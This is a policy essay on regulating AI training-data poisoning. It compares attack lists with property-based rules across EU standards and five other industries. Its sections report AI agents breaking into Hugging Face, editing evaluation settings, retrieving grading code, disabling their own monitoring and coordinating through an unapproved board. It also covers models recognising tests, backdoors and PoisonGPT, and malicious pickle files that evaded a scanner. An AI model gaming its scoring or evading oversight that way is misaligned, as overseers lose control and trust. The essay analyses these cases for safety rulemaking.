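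This advice was more useful because it named specific techniques. A developer told only to "protect the dataset against poisoning" would not learn that an expired domain is a problem, or that a hash solves it.

Some of the other advice has aged badly. The guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples if there are few of them, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues found that this may not help and can backfire. It also suggests that a sudden, dramatic change in a system's performance points to an attack and a slow one to ordinary drift in the data, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered may cause neither kind of change.

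Hash checks have held up better than advice about clean data because they detect any change to a file, whatever the poison looks like. The advice depends on how models learn from poisoned data, which researchers are still working out.

### The European timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
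| April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223, its separate baseline standard |
| May 2026 | The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, goes out for comment |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| January 2027 | Projected publication of the cybersecurity standard |
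| December 2027 | Duties begin for standalone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

According to the draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC planned to start the public comment period, called the enquiry, by 27 August 2025 but started it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The entry projects publication on 12 January 2027, more than 20 months after the original deadline. In Germany, comments were open until 15 July 2026, according to the draft's page at the German standards institute, DIN.

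The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from the Luxembourg government, includes a standard that CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026 but still shows prEN 18282 as under development.

A positive enquiry result could bring the standard out sooner but leave known gaps in it. Under the measures of October 2025, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they would then address any comments in the next version. If a researcher pointed out in June 2026 that the draft's measures would not stop Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues had published in February, the first edition could still appear unchanged, even if everyone on the committee agreed with the researcher.

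After a standard is published, the European Commission still reviews it before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission also planned to check drafts before they went out for comment, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been through the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and citation again takes about four months, companies will have roughly half a year to apply it before December. By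 then, the text that went out for comment will be 19 months old.

EN 18286 may have been the first standard to finish because it is about management, and a committee can agree on which procedures a company should have without agreeing on which defences work. But it also went out for comment about half a year before the cybersecurity draft, and one case is not enough to show why it finished first.

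The cybersecurity draft also depends on other standards. It leaves overall risk management to a companion draft, prEN 18228, which was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). German comments on the cybersecurity draft had closed two months before that period began, so people commenting on it did not have the version of prEN 18228 that DIN published in September.

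The late standards also delayed the law. The duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the duties to begin once the supporting standards were ready.

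A rule that states a property may last, but it can still be delayed if companies need a detailed list to know how to comply and that list isn't ready. The general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) needed no rewriting between 2024 and 2026, and it could have applied on the original date. The EU postponed it along with everything else because companies did not yet have the detail that would tell them how to comply.

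### An old edition in a new standard

ETSI worked faster, taking months rather than years. It published its text as a technical specification in April 2025, put it to a vote among national standards bodies from September to December, and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025. It moved quickly partly because it started from the UK government's finished code of practice and partly because the standard's provisions are short and general. ETSI also did not have to show the Commission that following the text meant complying with the AI Act.

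Yet the ETSI standard was slightly out of date when it appeared. Its principle on threat modelling refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for almost nine months. The NSA guidance of May 2025 also cites the 2023 edition.

Under ETSI's rules, if a reference has a date or version number, only that version applies. Otherwise, the latest version applies, including any amendments. The principle that cites a dated catalogue also cites MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, but without dates. A developer who consults all three in 2027 will therefore read two current catalogues and one that is three years old.

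The consequences are mild, because ETSI lists all these works as informative, so nobody has to follow them to comply. Neither ETSI's standard nor prEN 18282 has any normative references, which readers would have to apply, so neither can come to cover a new attack through a binding reference to an outside catalogue.

### Ways to update a rule faster

A drafter who wanted a rule to update automatically could use an undated normative reference, for example by requiring a company to consider every technique in the latest version of a named catalogue. The rule's content would then change the day the catalogue changed, without a vote or a comment period.

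The drawback is the fair notice problem. A company that complies with the rule could break it the next day because a private organisation added an entry to its online catalogue. Legislators may also be unwilling to let that organisation decide what the law requires. A grace period of, for example, six months for each new entry would help with fair notice, much like the deadlines in the US patching rule for pipelines. To address the legislators' concern, a public body could run the catalogue itself.

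Legislators can also move details into an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. The AI Act does this for the categories of high-risk system, which it lets the Commission change. The list of attacks, however, is in Article 15 itself, so changing it requires the full legislative procedure. The 2026 amendment was urgent by EU standards and still took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

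The draft standard prEN 18282 puts its examples of threats in an informative annex and its list of assets in a normative one. An outdated example does less harm when it isn't part of the requirements, but revising either annex still means publishing a new version of the standard.

Agencies can issue guidance at any time because it needs no legislation, but they do not always act quickly, as the 27 months before the NSA guidance show. Guidance is not binding, although a court or an inspector may later treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have known.

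Companies can do some of the updating themselves. ETSI requires organisations to keep all staff aware of the latest AI security threats and to revise staff training when substantial new threats emerge. A developer might therefore have to react to a paper within weeks, even though the text of the standard hasn't changed. An inspector could check compliance by choosing a well-known attack technique from the past year and asking when the company first discussed it.

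The EU has considered more drastic remedies for slow or poor standards. The Commission can write its own "common specifications". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked whether the Commission would use them to replace deficient AI standards. In October 2026, the Commission also proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

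Drafting standards faster reduces scrutiny of them. The October 2025 measures gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. The Commission had told a complainant that it could not share the standards committee's minutes with the public because of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies became more transparent. Outsiders who know about new attacks can point out what a draft lacks only if they can see it in time.

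### The case for lists

The delays above are a reason not to put lists of attacks in statutes and formal standards, but a much weaker reason not to use lists at all. Catalogues outside the law can change in weeks because their editors can revise them without a vote. OWASP took longer, at five months, but was still faster than any government document in the table.

A property clause may also look more up to date than it is. ETSI's provision that systems shall withstand adversarial attacks will sound just as current in ten years, but an inspector needs tests to decide whether a system complies, and tests become outdated. An inspector who used ETSI's own catalogue of tests, whose newest attack dates from 2020, would in practice be enforcing a six-year-old list, and the provision's broad wording would hide this. With an explicit list, anyone can see from the newest entry that the list is out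 of date.

A regulator whose rule states a property still has to pay someone to maintain a catalogue of specific attacks, or its inspectors will miss failures that the rule covers.

Fast updating also carries a risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues show in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that when developers retrain a defence on newly reported attacks, attackers can use those reports to poison it.

### An attacker inside the laboratory

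In July 2026, an attack came from AI agents, a source that most of the rules' wording had not anticipated. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

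Five agents also reached OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. They ran commands there, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

Evaluation is part of the training pipeline, and something similar could happen to the clinic's supplier. The supplier might ask an agent to prepare the fine-tuning data and raise the chatbot's test score, and the agent might raise the score by editing the test.

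Article 15(5) of the AI Act fits this case badly. It protects high-risk systems against "unauthorised third parties", and a company's own agent is not a third party to that company. The agent may not be a "party" at all, since the word normally means a person or an organisation. The wording fits the attack on Hugging Face better, because OpenAI is a third party to Hugging Face and to everyone who downloads models from it. But a website for sharing models is not a high-risk system.

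The draft prEN 18282 is inconsistent on this point. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", which is narrower still, since an agent pursuing a better score need not be malicious in the ordinary sense. Yet it defines an attack as any attempt to alter an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation, without specifying who makes the attempt. The agents' conduct therefore counts as an attack but falls outside the definition of cybersecurity.

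ETSI's duty to withstand attacks does not name an attacker either, but editing a settings file, like editing stored weights, involves no crafted input. Another ETSI provision fits the incident much better. It requires developers to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs, and to assess the risk of granting them. ETSI adopted this provision seven months before the incident and did not have to predict the incident to write it.

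Section 1513 of the US defence act has the same effect because its list of assets includes evaluation software. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to "unauthorised access" without specifying whose access it means.

Rules that describe the attacker therefore mostly fail to cover the agents, unlike rules that describe what must not be changed. A drafter could fix Article 15(5) by deleting "third parties" and covering any unauthorised attempt to alter the system.

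The word "unauthorised" is harder to apply to agents than to people. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). If the clinic's supplier told an agent to "fix whatever is blocking the test", an inspector would struggle to decide whether the supplier had authorised the edit. A rule would also have to require a record of what each agent may change.

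### Regulators and courts respond

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such an allegation depends on what a company should have foreseen, so the state did not need a rule that named attacks by agents.

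The suit came four months after the attack, which is faster than almost every step in the table of delays but still after the damage was done. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true, and until one does, other companies will not learn what counts as an adequate safeguard. Kaplow's account of general standards predicts both the speed and the uncertainty.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents in October as the first test of the EU's enforcement of its AI rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission presumably relied on the rules for general-purpose models, which already applied. The duties in Article 15 would not apply for another year.

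### Malicious models on a public repository

Attackers were using Hugging Face to spread malicious files well before the agents broke into it. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on the site that contained harmful code. One opened a connection that would let a stranger control the computer of anyone who loaded it. JFrog could not determine who was responsible, and some of the uploads may have been careless experiments by researchers.

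The problem comes from pickle, a common Python format for saving models. Besides numbers, a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. Hugging Face scans uploads for functions known to be dangerous.

A year later, ReversingLabs found two models that had got past the scanner, and described them in *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025). The attackers had put the harmful instructions at the start of each file and broken the rest. The scanner failed on the damaged files and did not flag them, but a computer loading one would run the instructions before reaching the damage.

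A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions is the software equivalent of a rule that names specific attacks, and it failed as the theory of regulation predicts. A better rule here would require a property, namely that loading a file of model weights cannot run hidden code. Developers can meet it by saving weights in a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout. An inspector could verify compliance by checking the format, though few properties in this field are so easy to state and check.

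The format does not protect against changes to the weights themselves. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model so that it gave a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. The edited model would have passed any check on its format, and it performed almost as well as the original on a standard test.

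The two kinds of file also fall into different legal classes. PoisonGPT counts as model poisoning under the AI Act if a developer builds on it. A file that runs hidden code is closer to ordinary malware. It would probably fail the test that Nolte and colleagues propose for AI-specific vulnerabilities, because a program with handwritten rules could carry the same code. The US defence act avoids this question by naming serialization attacks, which the European draft also defines.

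### What a few incidents leave unknown

The number of known incidents is weak evidence of the number of attacks. Suppose that 1,000 companies buy fine-tuning data, that attackers poison the data of 5% of them, and that 2% of the victims ever notice. One of the 50 cases would become known. A regulator would see the same single report if attackers had poisoned only one company's data and that company had noticed.

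Some attacks are also much easier to notice. A break-in leaves traces in the victim's logs, and anyone who examines a file can see if it opens a network connection. A backdoor in a chatbot may never be found. Public incidents are therefore mostly attacks on computers, but this doesn't mean that poisoned training data is rare or harmless.

Incident counts also depend on how openly companies report. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that published none might have safer agents or weaker monitoring, or it might be withholding incidents out of legal caution.

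These incidents can show only whether a particular wording covers something that happened. They can't show which form of rule prevents harm, because that would require comparing similar companies under different rules, and in 2026 the EU's high-risk duties applied to no one.

Mandatory reporting will fill some of the gaps. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which, in Morgan Lewis's summary, include death or serious harm to a person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Because this definition depends on harm, the clinic's supplier would apparently have nothing to report if it found poisoned pairs and deleted them before release. Other customers of the same contractor might keep training on its data.

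## What other industries learned from lists and goals

Rules for AI are too recent to show whether naming attacks or stating properties prevents more harm. Rules for payment cards, cars, nuclear plants, cryptography and vehicle emissions have a longer record, and in each case the rule or its test has had weaknesses that matter for AI training.

### Payment cards: a prescribed control or a stated objective

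Banks and card companies can require a business that handles card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Version 4.0, released in March 2022, introduced a second way to meet most of its requirements. Version 4.0.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), keeps both options. Under the "defined approach", a business installs the control that the standard prescribes, and an assessor follows the standard's test procedure for it. Under the "customized approach", the business may use any control that meets the requirement's stated objective.

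For example, the defined version of Requirement 5.2.2, on malicious software, calls for a product that "Detects all known types of malware" and removes, blocks or contains them. The objective is that "Malware cannot execute or infect other system components." A business could meet the objective by allowing its computers to run only approved programs, which would also stop most malware that nobody has seen before.

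The defined version is easier to check because the assessor examines the vendor's documentation and the product's settings. Another requirement is that the product update automatically, so the malware it recognises can change every day without anyone amending the standard. An AI regulator could copy this wording and require a filter that detects all known types of poisoned data. But Phantom Transfer showed that a filter can miss an attack even when it has a full description of it.

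The customized approach takes much more work. Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, lists the steps in an interview with the council's director of data security standards. The business has to describe each control and how it meets the objective in a controls matrix. It also has to write a targeted risk analysis showing that the control protects at least as well as the prescribed one, test the control, and explain how it will monitor it. According to the copy of the requirement on the site WithPCI, senior managers must approve the evidence, and the business must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months.

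The standard contains no test procedures for customized controls, so the assessor has to devise them. An assessor who helped design a control is not allowed to assess it. The security company usd describes a client that used a customized control to meet a requirement on copying card numbers during remote access. In *More Flexibility, More Security* (2026), usd concludes that such a project needs two assessors, one to advise the client and another to do the audit. A business that assesses itself by questionnaire can use the customized approach only if it brings in a qualified assessor.

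Figures on how many businesses use the customized approach do not appear to be public. The best evidence is a set of slides, apparently from 2024, in which Glover, an executive at an assessment company, wrote that it was "not used much so far" (*Ace Your PCI DSS v4.0 Assessment*). Breat (2022), in *Solving PCI DSS v4.0 Challenges With Confidence*, had recommended using only the defined approach in the first two years. The PCI Security Standards Council has since published guidance on the standard's flexible options because people often misunderstand them. The paperwork may have put businesses off, but many also had no reason to switch because their controls already met the defined version.

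Businesses do not always maintain the controls that a standard prescribes. In 2020, before the customized approach existed, Verizon found that an average of only 27.9% of organisations stayed fully compliant with PCI DSS, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) attributes part of the low compliance to the standard's reliance on banks to monitor businesses. The study found that security frameworks with stronger enforcement, such as public disclosure and action against licences, had higher rates of implementation. This is only an association, but it suggests that enforcement may matter as much as wording.

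The prescribed controls also took years to address one kind of attack. In 2018, criminals altered a script on British Airways' website and copied customers' card details as they typed them. Version 4.0 required businesses to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages and to detect tampering, but these requirements did not become mandatory until 31 March 2025, more than six years after the theft. Glover reports that in over 2,000 investigations of online shops, mostly small ones, investigators found card-stealing scripts on the shop's own pages in every case and never on the payment company's pages.

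A similar choice could suit AI developers of different sizes. The supplier of the clinic's chatbot could follow a prescribed list, with a hash for every file and a record of who wrote each training pair. A frontier laboratory could design its own defence and pay for someone to assess it. A customized card control has to protect at least as well as the prescribed one, but a laboratory would struggle to show this for its own defence because nobody knows how much protection any prescribed defence against poisoning provides.

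### Cars: a management system and a list of threats

Since January 2021, a United Nations regulation has set cybersecurity rules for cars in the countries that apply it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and manage risks, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The certificate is valid for up to three years.

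An annex lists about 30 broad threats, examples of how an attacker might carry them out, and measures against them. The manufacturer must consider every threat on the list "as well as any other relevant risk". If it skips any listed threat, the authority must refuse approval. The manufacturer must also use the listed measures where they are relevant to a risk, and find another if a measure is not sufficient. The annex therefore sets a minimum, whereas the EU's AI Act qualifies its list of attacks with "where appropriate".

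Officials have barely changed the list. *UN R155* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, records three amendments by early 2025. Going by their descriptions, only one affected the threats, by improving the explanations and examples of spoofing (sending a vehicle false messages that appear genuine). Of the other two, one clarified the transitional arrangements and one extended the regulation to motorcycles and similar vehicles. The site also lists a fourth amendment, which would clarify the regulation's scope and is due for a vote in March 2027.

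The breadth of the entries probably explains this better than slow procedure does, because new techniques usually fit an existing entry such as "Introduction of malware". Slow procedure is not the full explanation, since the proposal on spoofing dates from April 2023 and took effect on 5 January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and nine months is fast for an international regulation.

A method of car theft became public in 2023. Thieves pulled out a car's headlight, connected a device to the wiring behind it, and sent false messages indicating that the car's key was present. The annex already named malicious messages on a vehicle's internal network. But listing an attack does not protect cars already on the road, and the regulation's duties apply first to approvals of new types and only later to all new cars. When the EU extended the duties to all new cars in July 2024, Porsche stopped selling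 its petrol-powered Macan there instead of redesigning it.

The list covers poisoned training data fairly well, though its drafters probably did not have it in mind. If a supplier plants a backdoor in a model for recognising road signs and sells it to a carmaker, the carmaker has to consider the risk because the annex covers software "engineered to enable an attack". If the carmaker instead trains its own model on public photographs that an outsider has altered, that entry fits less well, and the words "any other relevant risk" have to cover the case.

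The regulation also partly addresses disagreement between inspectors. Authorities can interpret words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" leniently or strictly. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must send the other authorities its methods and criteria through a shared database. They have 14 days to comment, and if they cannot settle a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation. EU countries could use a similar process to agree on what "resilient" means in the AI Act.

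After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its defences still work. A carmaker can look for attacks in its vehicles' logs, but a yearly confirmation from the clinic's supplier would be weaker evidence, because an unused backdoor leaves no trace in the logs.

Many of the car measures also rest on mature technology. To counter spoofing, the annex requires a vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic and intact. Cryptography can do this whatever a false message contains. Drafters of AI rules would have few measures this reliable if they tried to pair one with each kind of poisoning.

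### Nuclear security: a specified attacker

US nuclear plants must be able to defeat a specified attacker, called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes this threat as a set of "adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms, and tactics". The public regulation outlines it, including armed assault, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The plants also know details that are not public.

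The design basis threat is a threat model that makes a broad property testable by having every inspector assume the same attacker. It sets limits on what that attacker can do, but doesn't prescribe where the plant should put its fences or guards.

The NRC tests plants by staging mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. A team with the characteristics of the design basis threat looks for weaknesses and attacks the site, while the plant's own guards defend it. Each plant identifies "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. This defines the attackers' success in physical terms.

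In 2025, the NRC completed 33 exercises during 18 inspections. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Ordinary inspections of records and equipment cannot produce this evidence, because a plant may have every required fence and camera and still lose to a well-planned attack.

The test's value depends on how well the specified attacker matches real ones. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after a truck bomb at the World Trade Center and an intruder who drove into the Three Mile Island plant, both in 1993. It strengthened the specified threat again in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, and added cyberattacks to the regulation in 2007. It decided against adding attacks by aircraft because it considered defending against them the responsibility of other parts of government. The NRC continues to assess whether the threat needs changing, according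 to a 2023 NRC report, but the largest public revisions followed real attacks.

Cost can also affect the choice of attacker. In *Nuclear Power Plants*, the US Government Accountability Office (2006) found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft of the 2003 revision after the industry objected, which made it look as if they were choosing threats based on what companies could afford to defend against. In 2004, the industry hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although it also supplied guards to many of the plants.

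Regulators and critics still disagree about how much nuclear security rules should prescribe. In June 2026, the NRC proposed to replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) lists efficiency as an aim of the proposal, which followed a presidential order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the changes would let owners greatly weaken their protection to save money. Both could be right, because a flexible rule lets a company drop useful precautions as well as useless ones. The result depends on how rigorously the NRC tests the remaining protection.

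Of the five cases, this is the easiest to turn into a rule for training data. For the clinic's chatbot, a regulator could specify the attacker as a contractor who writes all 20,000 pairs, knows which filters the supplier uses and has a capable language model, but cannot touch the base model or the training code. A test team with the same powers and limits would poison a copy of the dataset, and the supplier would then filter the data and train the model as usual. If the team could make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, the supplier would fail. The rule would not need to name a technique or decide whether to limit the number or the percentage of poisoned pairs, because the team could choose how to poison the data and how many pairs to poison.

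AI testers would have some advantages. They can attack a complete copy of the system, repeat the attack many times and use real poisoned data without endangering anyone. But their results would go out of date faster. The amount a small armed group can carry is limited and changes slowly, while a new paper can make a contractor far more dangerous in a day without giving them any new access. A team that failed in January might succeed in June under the same threat model, so the regulator would have to repeat the test when attack research advanced.

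### Cryptography: an attack from outside the model

Cryptographers define security more precisely than any other field in this comparison. In a common definition, an attacker picks two messages, a computer encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker may also request encryptions of other messages. If *b* is the message the computer picked and *b′* is the attacker's guess, the system is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

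$$\left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is too small to matter. The definition names no attack technique. A proof that a system meets it covers every efficient technique, as long as the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs that the definition allows.

In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Paul Kocher (1996) used the time a computation takes, which the definitions left out. A simple program for decrypting messages with RSA, a widely used system, works through the secret key bit by bit, doing an extra multiplication for each 1 but not for each 0. The time that multiplication takes depends on the message. An attacker who times many decryptions can guess the first bit, predict which messages should take longer if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with the measurements. The attacker then does the same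 for the next bit.

The mathematical guarantees were still correct, but real devices gave attackers more information than the guarantees assumed. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed that attackers could recover keys from small variations in a device's power use.

Standards bodies responded by naming the attacks, but they were slow to do it. In 2001, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, FIPS 140-2, mentioned timing and power analysis as attacks that did not yet have testable requirements. An international standard with test methods, ISO/IEC 17825, followed in 2016, 20 years after Kocher's paper. In 2019, FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 and adopted an international framework that has a section on such attacks and calls for testing against approved metrics at its two highest security levels.

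ISO/IEC 17825 names classes of attack, but its main test for power analysis does not carry out every attack in the class. The laboratory measures a device's power use many times while it processes one fixed input, and many times while it processes random inputs. It then checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

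Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure the spread of each group, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of measurements. Testers commonly treat *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign that the device leaks information, and they don't need to know how an attacker would use the leak.

Whether a device passes depends heavily on the number of measurements. If the averages differ by 5% of the spread, 5,000 measurements in each group will give a *t* of about 2.5, and the device will pass roughly 98% of the time. With 50,000 in each group, *t* will be about 7.9, and the device will almost certainly fail. An attacker who takes more measurements than the laboratory did can therefore exploit a device that passed. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald (2019) found "grave issues" in how the standard applied this kind of test and questioned whether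 leak detection alone can establish that a device is secure.

The US programme was also slow to require these tests. NIST reserved a document for the approved metrics. Until it had defined them, it told laboratories to treat defences against these attacks under a general heading for "other attacks", where the requirements are based on the defences a vendor claims. In the early years of FIPS 140-3, a product could therefore be validated without passing a standard test for timing or power leaks.

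Later research also undermined a standard defence, which was to write code that takes the same number of processor cycles whatever the key is. In 2022, *Hertzbleed* showed that some processors change their speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data. The researchers recovered a key over a network from code written to run in constant time.

Subliminal learning resembles the timing attack because the trait reached the student by a route that content filters do not cover. As in the leak test, an inspector could look for what a whole class of attacks needs instead of running each attack. The clinic's supplier could train one copy of the model on the contractor's pairs and another on trusted pairs, then compare their behaviour on many unrelated subjects. This is harder than testing a cryptographic device, where any dependence of power use on the secret key is a fault.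 Training data are supposed to change a model, so an inspector would have to decide which differences are faults.

### Vehicle emissions: a product that recognises its test

US regulators limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car may emit, and the limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams per mile. To measure emissions, a laboratory puts the car on rollers and a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. The rule specifies an outcome, with an exact threshold and a highly repeatable test.

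Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to recognise when they were undergoing an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its full emission controls during the test, which takes place on rollers with nobody turning the wheel. It reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

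Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads and measuring their emissions with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid for the tests. The researchers reported in 2014 that one car generally met the limit on the road. The other two, both Volkswagens, emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had met it in a laboratory.

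Besides the measured limit, the law banned "defeat devices", which make emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. This property requirement made Volkswagen's software illegal even though the cars passed the official test. But that test could not detect a defeat device, and the cheating had lasted about six years by the time the company confessed.

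Regulators then made the tests harder to recognise. The Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions that occur in normal driving. From 2017, the EU required new models to pass an on-road test, which it had begun preparing before the scandal. Results from such a test are less repeatable because traffic, hills and weather vary, which is partly why the EU initially allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

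An AI model may also recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people 0.92. Newer models may well do better. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

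$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1 - s)\,p$$

where *p* is its true failure rate and *s* is the share of test requests it recognises. A model that fails 20% of the time in real use and recognises 90% of the test requests will appear to fail only 2% of the time. Running more tests will only measure the 2% more precisely.

The car industry's remedy is to measure ordinary use. The clinic could take real questions from patients, remove identifying details, and compare the chatbot's answers to them with its answers in the official test. A large gap would be a warning even if nobody could explain it. Investigators could find Volkswagen's test detection in the engine software, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. A rule could also ban behaviour that gets worse when nobody is testing, as the law on defeat devices does. The ban should not depend on intent, because training could produce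 such behaviour without any engineer planning it.

Volkswagen's cars polluted too much in ordinary driving, so any researcher with the right instruments could detect the problem. But measuring ordinary use would do little to reveal an AI backdoor with a rare trigger.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | What the rule fixes | Who checks | How it failed | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
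| Payment cards | A prescribed control, or an objective | Assessors, or the business itself | Low compliance; slow to cover altered payment pages | New versions, with years to comply |
| Cars | A management system and a minimum list of threats | National approval authorities and their test services | Cars already on the road stayed exposed to a named threat | One small change to the threat examples in nearly six years |
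| Nuclear plants | The attacker that a plant must defeat | The NRC, through inspections and mock attacks | Revised after real attacks; industry influence on the threat | Orders and new regulations |
| Cryptographic products | A framework with classes of attack to test for | Accredited laboratories and government validators | Attackers used information that the model left out | New standards, about 20 years after the first attack |
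| Diesel cars | A limit on measured emissions and a ban on defeat devices | Carmakers and government laboratories | Cars recognised the test | Road tests and less predictable conditions |

In several of these systems, the checker depends on the industry it checks. Businesses hire the assessors who check their payment card security, vendors pay the laboratories that test their cryptographic products, and the nuclear industry supplied its own mock attackers. Changing the wording of a rule would not remove that conflict of interest.

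The people who found the timing attack and Volkswagen's software worked outside the official checks. They did not need permission, because a researcher can time a device or drive a car that is on public sale. An outside researcher can also question the clinic's chatbot without permission, but cannot see its training data or find out who wrote that data unless a rule provides access.
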